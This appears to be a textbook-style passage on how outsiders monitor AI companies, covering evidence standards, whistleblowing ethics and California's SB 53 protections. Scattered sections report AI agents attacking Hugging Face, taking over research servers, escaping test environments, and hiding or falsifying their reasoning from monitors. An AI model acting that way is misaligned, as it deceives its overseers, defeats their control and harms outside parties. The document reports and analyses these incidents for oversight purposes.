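In June 2025 the Midas Project and another nonprofit, the Tech Oversight Project, published The OpenAI Files, a website that gathers documented concerns about OpenAI's leadership, governance and culture. The site draws on court records, company documents, press reports and statements by former staff. Such a collection can show a pattern that no single article does. Critics of the company chose what to include, so readers who want a balanced account need to look elsewhere for evidence in its favour. OpenAI later subpoenaed the Midas Project.

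Court records are especially useful because a lawsuit can make internal papers public. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, for example, released emails from the company's early years. But a complaint contains only one side's allegations. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), describes attempts by AI agents to hack a university library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Its footnotes cite news reports for these events, so using the filing to confirm those reports would count one source twice.

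Official complaints also need checking against other accounts. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI said it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company detected suspicious activity and then linked it to the breach. The two accounts may be compatible, since Hugging Face had already made the breach public, but a monitor should cite both.

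Incident databases collect reports of harm or near-harm involving many companies. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group reports of the same event under one number. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news. Developers and journalists can use these collections to check whether a kind of failure has happened before.

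Incident databases are much less useful for measuring whether AI is becoming more dangerous. The number of recorded incidents is roughly the number of uses times the failure rate times the share of failures that somebody reports. If use triples while the failure rate halves and reporting stays the same, the database grows one and a half times as fast even though each use is safer. Failures that nobody outside the company notices never enter the count. A database that relied on the news could not have listed the Medicare breach until the government announced it.

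### Gas turbines in Memphis

A data centre needs buildings, electricity and cooling, which leave physical traces that are hard to hide. In 2024 xAI opened a data centre called Colossus in a former appliance factory in south-west Memphis, Tennessee. The local grid could not supply enough power at first, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. Such turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Residents of the mostly Black neighbourhoods nearby already lived beside heavy industry. The county health department held that the turbines needed no permit for their first 364 days on site. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15 of them.

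The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit that litigates on behalf of local groups, obtained aerial photographs that spring and counted 35 turbines. The mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 were running. An idle turbine looks much like a working one in an ordinary photograph, so the Center then obtained images from a thermal camera, which records heat instead of visible light. They showed 33 of the 35 turbines giving off heat.

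The claim was that xAI was running more turbines than officials had acknowledged, and the relevant law was the federal Clean Air Act, which requires large new sources of pollution to get a permit first. The images were good evidence that turbines were running at that moment, but not of how long each had run or how much it emitted. The Center estimated that the turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but that figure was calculated and deserves less confidence than the turbine count. In June the city reported that its own air tests had found no dangerous levels of pollution. The Center objected that the tests had left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog. The dispute was much like the one over bucket samples in Norco.

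The health department granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had already given notice that it intended to sue, and joined other groups in appealing the permit. The dispute moved a few miles south to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had installed turbines to power a second data centre. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule rejecting the argument that trailer-mounted turbines count as mobile engines and so don't need the usual permits. Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom, flew a thermal camera over the Southaven site soon afterwards and reported that more than a dozen turbines without permits were still running. Mississippi regulators approved a permit for 41 turbines in March. In April the NAACP sued xAI in federal court, alleging that the company had operated 27 turbines without a permit.

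The thermal images contradicted a specific claim by an official, but officials still granted permits in both states. The monitors could cite a legal limit and had evidence that anyone could understand, but they still needed lawyers to press the case.

Outsiders can also use physical traces to roughly estimate a site's computing power. If each AI chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, a site that draws 150 megawatts can run about 107,000 chips. The estimate depends on the site's actual consumption, which may be well below the capacity of its turbines, and does not show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

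### Standards of evidence

The most detailed guide to gathering evidence online is the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, published in 2020 by the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the United Nations human rights office. It is meant for investigators of war crimes and human rights abuses, who often work from videos that strangers have posted. An accusation that an AI company broke its safety framework rarely needs the same rigour, but monitors can follow the same practices.

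Archiving comes first because web pages change. The Protocol advises investigators to save a page's address, a full image of it, its underlying code, and the date and time of capture. It also advises them to compute a hash, a short string of characters derived from a file. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different hash, so anyone can later confirm that the saved copy is unaltered. A hash cannot show that the copy was faithful when it was made, so a monitor should also save the page to an independent archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine.

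The date of a saved document matters as much as its text. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, the Midas Project had to hold OpenAI to the framework in force on the day of release. If OpenAI had later rewritten the sentence about safeguards and no copy of the old version had survived, nobody could have judged whether the original wording was ambiguous.

Chain of custody is a record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence and what they did with it. It matters a great deal for a thermal image, because a court may want to know who flew the aircraft, when, with what camera, and whether anyone edited the file. It hardly matters for a system card that anyone can download from the company. If an insider passed on a document, a log of its origin could lead the company to that person, so the Protocol's advice on security and on collecting no more personal data than necessary is important here.

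A second source corroborates the first only if it is independent. Capital's account of the September allegation relays Fortune's, so it adds useful details but no corroboration. A thermal image and an official's list of permitted turbines are independent because they come from different people with different interests.

The company should have a chance to reply before publication, a practice that comes from journalism more than from the Protocol. Gallagher's article shows how much a reply can add. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance, and the Midas Project asked where they were. A spokesperson said Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations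 applied. When asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations, which it did not publish. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on that newer model. The timing fits that inference, but the article's evidence does not prove it.

Honest monitors also correct their mistakes in public. Fortune updated its February story on the day it appeared, moving OpenAI's denial higher, changing the headline to show that the company disputed the claim, and adding a note listing the changes. Gallagher's article contains a slip. She writes that another xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had an "honesty rate of 49%", just below the threshold. But xAI's limit was on how often a model lies, so a model that was honest only 49 percent of the time would have failed. She presumably meant that it lied 49 percent of the time, which would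 put it just inside the limit.

### How false alarms arise

Some false alarms come from automatic tools. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that records changes to company policies, flagged a new version of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework web page on 4 September. It had saved a dated copy and a hash of each version, and the hashes differed. The framework itself had not changed. OpenAI had only replaced a link to a related article about the Hugging Face incident with one about GPT-6 Astra. ConductAtlas described the change accurately, but someone who saw only the alert could have accused OpenAI of rewriting its safety policy a day after launching a model.

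Outside monitors can also be misled by fabricated reports. *California's AI Safety Law Gets Its First Test Case* (Moynihan, 2026) describes a 23-page complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, with fourteen exhibits, submitted to California Attorney General Maria Ramirez. The state's attorney general is Rob Bonta, and Fortune's reports describe the Midas Project's allegation without mentioning a formal complaint. The article gets enough of the real dispute right to seem credible, but checking the attorney general's name on an official website would expose the fabrication. A monitor who repeated it would give OpenAI an easy way to dismiss the genuine finding.

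A monitor can quote a company's framework correctly and still misunderstand what the company committed to by reading it too strictly. Asking the company before publishing catches many of these errors, but the company has an interest in claiming afterward that its wording was ambiguous. The best protection is to print the disputed sentence in full beside the company's explanation, so that readers can judge both.

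### What outsiders cannot reach

Unreleased models usually have no system card, and even a published card can be a summary. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.3-Codex card that its account of cyber safeguards condensed an internal report that contained details unsuitable for the public, including information attackers could use. That is a fair reason to withhold some details, but outsiders can't check whether the full report supports the summary.

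Investigators with more authority have run into similar limits. Bonta's complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number no volunteer could have worked out from public documents.

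Even investigators invited by a company may see only part of the evidence. According to *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete that is sharply critical of OpenAI, the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack were not allowed to examine a later incident in which agents took over a cluster of OpenAI's research servers. If that is right, only current and former OpenAI staff can describe the takeover in detail.

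## What whistleblowing is, and when it is justified

If only current and former staff can describe a dangerous event, the public depends on them to speak. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about when an employee may do so and when she must. The word "whistleblowing" apparently dates from that decade, according to *Whistle Blowing* (Cooke, 2015), which describes the practice as the disclosure of wrongdoing inside an organisation, typically by one of its members. In 1985 the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli defined it as the disclosure, by present or former members, of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to people or organisations that may be able to do something about them. Many researchers still use this definition. It includes practices that are legal, which matters for AI because much of what worries staff breaks no law.

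### Leaks, resignations and open letters

Suppose again that Ruth Tierney works for the company and knows that its new model failed the test on biological weapons. If she quits and says publicly that she no longer trusts the company's testing, she has resigned in protest, but nobody could open an investigation based on that opinion. If her farewell post says that the model failed in March and the company released it in April, she has also blown the whistle.

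An open letter is a public request signed by many people. It can show that a worry is common among staff, but a letter with a thousand signatures rarely contains a fact that only a few of the signers know. Unlike whistleblowing, a leak does not have to be about wrongdoing.

Two researchers resigned in protest in February 2026 without revealing much. According to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, Zoë Hitzig quit OpenAI and objected in a New York Times essay to the company's reported plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She argued that users had confided medical fears and relationship troubles to the chatbot, and that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to steer them in ways nobody yet understands. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in a published resignation letter that "the world is in peril". He hinted that the company found it hard to act on its values but,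 unlike Hitzig, he named no specific decision that readers could check, at least in the passages that Scripps News quotes.

### De George, Davis and Bok

Most accounts assume that whistleblowing needs justification. Boot (2022) explains in *Whistleblowing, ethics of* that people often regard it as wrong in itself, even if other reasons can outweigh the wrong. He also asks whether it can ever be a duty, given how badly whistleblowers often fare.

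The philosopher Richard De George worked out his answer around the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. He set five conditions:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the danger to her immediate superior and made her moral concern clear.
3. If the superior did nothing effective, she has exhausted the other channels inside the company, up to the board where possible.
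4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. She has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

De George thought that she may go public when the first three conditions hold and must do so when all five hold. His argument rests on the principle that people must prevent serious harm to others when doing so requires little sacrifice, which Ethics Sage, a business ethics site, calls the standard theory. By taking the internal steps first, she respects her employer's claim on her and gives it a chance to fix the problem quietly. The evidence and the chance of success matter because an accusation that convinces nobody can ruin her without protecting anyone.

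Michael Davis, another philosopher, made the best-known objection in 1996, pointing to three facts that fit the theory badly. Whistleblowers usually suffer greatly for speaking out, so a duty that holds only when they would suffer little would excuse nearly all of them. Many reveal fraud or deceit that injures nobody in De George's sense. And they seldom prevent the harm they do reveal. Davis therefore based the duty on whistleblowers' own involvement rather than on preventing harm. They are "generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal", he wrote, in a passage quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*.

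On Davis's theory, an employee must speak out when what she knows comes from her work, she belongs to the organisation voluntarily, and she believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is doing serious moral wrong and that her own work will contribute to it unless she reveals it. Both beliefs must be justified and true. The duty holds even if speaking out has no prospect of stopping the wrong, because its purpose is to end her own part in it.

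Davis's theory leaves out people who know about a danger but did not contribute to it. A cook in the company's canteen who finds the failed test result on a tray has no duty under the theory, because the cook did not work on the model, although the danger is the same. The theory also doesn't easily explain why an engineer can't resign in silence. Davis could reply that her past work stays in the product after she leaves. That is convincing for someone who designed a faulty part, but less so for someone who wrote its manual.

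In the early 1980s, Sissela Bok identified three elements of whistleblowing, each with its own demands. Whistleblowing is dissent, so whistleblowers must get the facts right and be sure that the public has a stake in them. It is a breach of loyalty to colleagues and employer, so they should first try every other route that has a reasonable chance of working. And it is an accusation against particular people, so they should be fair to the accused, examine their own motives and, where they can, sign their names. Bok also thought that the alarm should concern a present or imminent threat, because risks far in the future lack the urgency and the connection to identifiable people needed to justify an accusation.

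Some philosophers reject the premise that employees owe their company loyalty. Ronald Duska argued that a company is an instrument for making money, and that employees owe loyalty only to people who would make sacrifices for them in return. If he is right, whistleblowing is not disloyal to the company, although it may still wrong colleagues. Bok also offers no method for weighing her considerations when they conflict, for example when signing a complaint would end a whistleblower's career.

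### Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber rings sealed the joints between each rocket's sections. After a cold launch in January 1985, he found that hot gas had got past some of the rings. In July he warned his managers in a memo that a joint failure could cost lives.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast in Florida, Boisjoly and his colleagues urged NASA by telephone not to launch Challenger the next day. They recommended waiting until the joints were at least as warm as on that earlier flight, about 53°F (12°C). NASA officials objected. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off and all seven astronauts died.

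Boisjoly told nobody outside the two organisations that night, but he later testified to the presidential commission investigating the accident and gave it his memos. Colleagues and managers shunned him. He went on sick leave that summer and never returned to his job, and his lawsuits against the company failed.

On De George's account, Boisjoly had no duty to telephone a newspaper on the eve of the launch. The threatened harm was grave and he had reported it, but he had not gone to the top of either organisation and had only hours left to do so. His evidence was also not convincing enough. The engineers' charts showed only the flights with damaged rings, and some of those launches had been in warm weather. The commission later added the flights without damage and found that all four launches at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Nobody had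 made that comparison before the launch, though an impartial observer would have found it much more persuasive.

Davis thought that the testimony exposed a weakness in De George's theory, since it came too late to save the crew but most people regard it as a model of whistleblowing. In his view, the wrong was the company's misleading explanation of its decision, and an engineer who had worked on the joint would have been complicit in it if he had kept quiet. De George's defenders answer that the danger was not over, because NASA intended to fly the shuttle again and other crews would have depended on the same joint. That reply seems right about the joint, but unlike Davis's theory, it does not explain why the testimony would still have been admirable if NASA had already scrapped the shuttle.

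Boisjoly also did well by Bok's standards. He accused people under his own name, before a body that could question both sides, after he had tried to persuade them in private.

### A danger that may never come

Boisjoly feared a known kind of failure on a particular morning, whereas many AI researchers fear that a future model will escape human control. That may never happen, and experts disagree about the risk. Training a more capable model is also generally legal, so a researcher who objects to it often has no offence to report.

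SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports a survey of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe was 10 percent, and the average was 18 percent. Only about a tenth of the people contacted replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer.

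Numbers like these are hard to fit to De George's first condition, which assumes that the product will do harm. The natural fix is to count the probability of harm as well as its size. A 1 percent chance of killing a million people is an expected loss of 10,000 lives, and nobody would excuse an engineer for ignoring a bridge that had killed that many. The fourth condition is harder to fix, because no document can convince an impartial observer of a probability when specialists' estimates differ by a factor of ten. But a document can show that a model failed a test, or that managers knew it had escaped from a test environment. An employee with such a document can meet De George's standard without settling the dispute over the probability.

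His second and third conditions assume that someone higher up does not know about the danger or does not care. Chief executives of AI companies often say publicly that they fear the danger too but carry on because of competition, so an employee who reports it up the chain tells them nothing new.

Under Davis's theory, the duty to blow the whistle depends on whether building such a model is already a serious wrong. A researcher might argue that exposing billions of people to a risk they never accepted wrongs them even if the gamble succeeds. Someone who thinks a careful company reduces the danger by staying ahead of careless ones will deny this. On Davis's theory, one of the two has a false belief and therefore no duty.

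Oxford University Press mentions another justification, that whistleblowing is right whenever it increases people's autonomy. This justification suits AI better than it suits most industries, because voters cannot decide how much risk to accept if only employees know what the risks are. It is too permissive as a general rule, since publishing instructions for making a weapon also increases some people's autonomy.

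### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of major AI companies published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Rodríguez, 2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because those focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

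The letter asked companies for four commitments: to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks; to set up an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body; to support open criticism as long as staff protect trade secrets; and not to punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The last request is close to De George's third condition. The signatories accepted that staff should use an adequate internal route once one existed, but said they should be free to go public until then.

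OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate, and pointed to its anonymous hotline. The headline of Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was a fair question, since the letter described no incident and named no dangerous model. By the definition above, the signatories had asked for the right to blow the whistle but had not yet done so. The column also traces a pattern at Meta, Google and then OpenAI in which idealistic staff run into obstacles and speak out, and the company then dissolves their team and declares its work everyone's responsibility.

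One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already expected to lose most of his family's wealth to keep that right. When he left OpenAI's governance team in April 2024, the company asked him to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising it for life. Former staff who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he valued his shares at about $1.7 million. After the news site Vox described the terms in May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. The company said it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares, and it released former staff from the promise not to criticise it.

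Kokotajlo disclosed nothing by refusing to sign, so De George's conditions hardly apply to his refusal. Davis's theory explains it well, because signing would have helped to hide whatever he later came to think was wrong. He then used his freedom to make a claim that others could check, telling the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the approval of a joint safety board. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. The lapse was small compared with the dangers he fears from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), but it is better evidence about how a company treats its own rules than any forecast.

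### The staff warnings of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* was an open letter published in late July 2026, within days of OpenAI admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter warned of a real risk that AI research done by AI would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

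The letter had 1,224 signatures when he wrote, and eventually more than 1,300. By one count that Zvi quotes, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, the signers included 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Both companies endorsed the letter, though OpenAI said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future".

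When the chief executive signs, the company has no dissent to punish and no accusation to answer. The signatories showed how widely they shared a worry but gave no evidence for it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about extinction from AI, complained that the wording was too soft. He said "emerging risks" could mean today's escapes from test environments or machines that replace humanity, and that readers would assume the milder meaning. Zvi agreed that the vagueness was deliberate and thought it worth the extra signatures. Bok's demand for accuracy counts against Zvi's view, because a warning is incomplete if it lets the public underestimate what its signatories fear.

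Jacob Coxon gave a much blunter warning on 8 September, when he resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns*, 2026). He said that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but believed they had to get there first because no rival would act as responsibly. *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (Financial Express, 2026) quotes his claim that AI's own developers sincerely think the technology may wipe out humanity before 2030. He based his warning on his own experience at the two companies, and the reports of his posts mention no document or unpublished incident.

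Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (making models do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the most senior staff were the most worried. Their statements support Coxon's account of what people inside the company believe, but don't establish that the belief is correct. Hubinger also wrote that present models posed little risk and that he feared future systems that improve themselves. The warning is therefore weakest on Bok's test of an imminent threat, unless those systems are as close as Hubinger thinks.

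Neither company answered Coxon directly, according to Mint. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would consider slowing down, perhaps alongside rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace four days after Coxon's resignation. Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views, but they may not have prompted these responses. Pachocki had called for voluntary slowdowns two days before Coxon resigned, and staff had been meeting about the problem since July. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times.

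Coxon mainly resigned in protest, but what he said about his colleagues' private views was partly whistleblowing. Davis's theory fits him closely, since he had worked on the training he condemned. De George's theory would not have required him to speak, because he had little documentary evidence and could not have predicted such an audience. His later pledge to donate his equity, which Zvi noted in *AI #195* in November, is also relevant for people who question his motives. A few weeks after Coxon, David Robinson left OpenAI's Safety Systems team and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

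The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff tried to help workers give such warnings together. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it two days after Coxon's posts. The Irish Times reports that it aims to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin urged people thinking of leaving to consider what leverage they had by staying. The announcement made no allegation. A group can weaken Davis's point about the burden, because a company finds it harder to dismiss forty people than one. It can also check a member's evidence before she goes public, though every extra person who sees a confidential document makes a leak more likely.

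Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, filmed interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It had published 12 of the 22 interviews on frominside.ai when SMARTmania reported on them. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more and said he stays only because he believes his work reduces the danger. Jeffrey Ladish, the only participant from Anthropic, left because he wanted real government oversight.

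These people speak under their own names, as Bok would want, but they offer estimates and reasons where De George would ask for documents. They accuse no company of a particular act, so a company has little to answer. Palisade admits that its sample is not representative. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more willing to take part, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, answered the suspicion that talk of extinction is a form of advertising by saying that viewers should distrust her because the laboratory pays her.

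Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. On 1 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three people, whom the Wall Street Journal identified as Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that all three had been posting about AI safety. OpenAI accused them of handling sensitive information outside its procedures. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, they were also accused of passing material to an outside safety organisation. The reports did not identify the material or the organisation.

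The three replied with an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that they denied being the source of an article in The Information about security concerns over the company's latest model. They urged OpenAI to let in the outside safety monitors it had promised and to keep its models' reasoning open to inspection. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reports that they also feared the dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to speak. OpenAI's research leaders answered on 9 October that the breach went beyond what the letter described and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces their statement.

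Both sides may be telling the truth as they see it, since a researcher who gives a safety evaluator more than the contract allows may think of it as cooperation while her employer sees a leak. OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* could not identify what they were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner later said that his offence was sharing a document about safety with three outside researchers for their comments. Without the documents, outsiders can't tell whether any of the five was a whistleblower, so these cases don't show employees which disclosures are allowed.

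Less than two months after the October dismissals, more than two dozen people spoke anonymously to Axios. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) describes them as familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, though some worked elsewhere. They said that unreleased models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

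This was the most specific of the year's warnings and the hardest to assess. Its two dozen sources provide little more corroboration than one would if most of them heard the same internal briefing. The article gives no test results. The Hugging Face attack supports the claim about containment, since an unreleased model took part in it. Bok's objection to anonymous accusation applies, because the executives cannot answer people they cannot identify, although the sources had recent reasons to stay anonymous. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed training a recent model to improve its security.

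### The case against going public

Colleagues have a better claim to loyalty than companies do. Researchers who expect one another to publish internal arguments will write fewer of them down, and safety work depends on people recording bad news. OpenAI's research leaders made a similar point when they wrote that they could not do their work "without a high degree of trust". This is a strong argument against publishing a colleague's half-formed doubts, but a much weaker one against reporting a decision the company has already made. Companies can also earn the same trust by acting on what staff report. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that staff who object, quit or speak out have achieved a lot for the effort involved, partly because companies fear losing talented people who decide their employer is in the wrong. He advocates such pressure, but the reaction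 to Coxon suggests that the fear is real.

Warnings can also be wrong, and forecasts of catastrophe are unusually hard to disprove. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 percent and another puts it at 1 percent. They therefore give ten safe years chances of 90 and 99 percent. If the ten years do pass safely, someone who trusted them equally at the start should put about 48 percent of her confidence in the first and 52 percent in the second. This supports Zvi's point in *AI #194* that people who warn of a real possibility should lose only some credibility if it does not come about. But a prediction that a decade of safety barely counts against can't serve as evidence. Kokotajlo's statement about Bing could have been shown false within days, which is why Microsoft's confirmation was informative.

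Frightening claims also spread further than careful ones. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, observed that researchers had warned for years with little effect, and that the views that finally reached the wider public were among the most extreme. People who repeat Hubinger's 10 percent figure can easily leave out his remark that present models carry low risk. In this case most of the visible response was political. Members of Congress from both parties called for investigations, a reasonable response when employees say that their companies are endangering the public. Fear could still produce a hasty law or drive some listeners to despair, so those who warn should repeat their caveats along with their numbers.

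A disclosure can reveal a training method to rivals or show attackers how to exploit a flaw. In October 2026 a leak exposed a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, one day before the fix was available. Zvi described the resulting scramble in *AI #191*. In the same week someone leaked a draft federal law Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Wiblin reports that the draft would have stopped states from requiring AI companies to publish their safety plans. This leak showed the public what a company wanted from lawmakers without giving attackers anything they could use.

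The same distinction applies inside AI companies. Coxon's account of his colleagues' beliefs would not have helped anyone build or attack a model, but a step-by-step description of how an agent escaped its test environment could, even if its writer was trying to prevent the next escape. A whistleblower with that kind of information can publish the fact of the escape, its date and the company's response, and give the method only to people who can repair the flaw or investigate the company.

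## Whistleblower protection in the United States

In most American jobs, the employer can dismiss a worker at any time and for almost any reason, a rule called employment at will. An employer can therefore lawfully fire an engineer for warning of a danger unless a statute forbids it. Congress has passed such statutes for individual industries, including aviation, nuclear power and finance, but not for AI. Staff at AI companies rely mainly on state law.

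Whether a disclosure is protected depends on who makes it, what it is about, who receives it, and how good the speaker's reasons are for believing it. Suppose again that Ruth Tierney works for the company and knows that its model failed the test on biological weapons. The law where she works may protect only staff in certain jobs. It may cover breaches of law but not legal dangers, or reports to a regulator but not to a newspaper. The usual standard is "reasonable cause", which means that a sensible person with her information could have reached the same conclusion, even if it later proves wrong. Some rules require only good faith, meaning that she honestly believes what she reports. If her report meets all four conditions, the company can still dismiss her, but she can then sue with a good chance of winning.

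### Sections 1107 to 1107.2 of California's Labor Code

SB 53 added these sections from 1 January 2026. They apply to frontier developers, including those that have only started to train a model above the Act's computing threshold. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have an extra duty. Outsiders cannot always tell which companies qualify. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. Anthropic had by then published a framework for complying with the law.

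The rule on dangers protects only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Act lists four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or loss of property.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
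3. The developer loses control of a model, and someone is hurt or killed.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

LawAI points out that a broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security, because stolen weights are on the list, while a narrow reading would cover only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks the wording is broad enough to include most people whose work relates to safety, but expects a court may have to decide.

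A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from the company's work puts public health or safety in specific and substantial danger, or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules. Under the definition reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*, a catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material, and must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user. Under section 1107.2, a fall in share value does not count as damage.

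These conditions exclude many concerns. Hubinger's 10 percent estimate that AI will kill everyone within a decade would probably not qualify, because it is about future models and not a specific danger from his employer's present activities. The July attack on Hugging Face was a cyberattack of the kind the Act lists, but an OpenAI employee who reported the warning signs in June would still have had to argue that the agents could foreseeably cause a billion dollars of damage, or dozens of casualties, in one incident. If the likely harm was purely financial, the company could also have argued that nobody's health or safety was at stake.

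A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The Act lets her go to the attorney general first, without taking the internal steps that De George thought a whistleblower owed her employer. The list does not include reporters, outside safety organisations or California's Office of Emergency Services, although companies must send their own incident reports to that office.

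Section 1107.1, as published by FindLaw, bars developers from making or enforcing any policy or contract that prevents these disclosures. Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either through a workplace notice or in writing each year. Large developers must also run an internal process that lets covered employees report anonymously. They must update the employee who made the report every month on the investigation and any action taken. At least quarterly, they must share reports and responses with their officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

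LawAI found that an employee may use the Act's anonymous reporting process if she believes her report in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause to believe it. For example, an employee might honestly but unreasonably misread a chart, file an anonymous report and then be identified. Although he used the process as the Act allows, the company could punish him without breaking section 1107.1.

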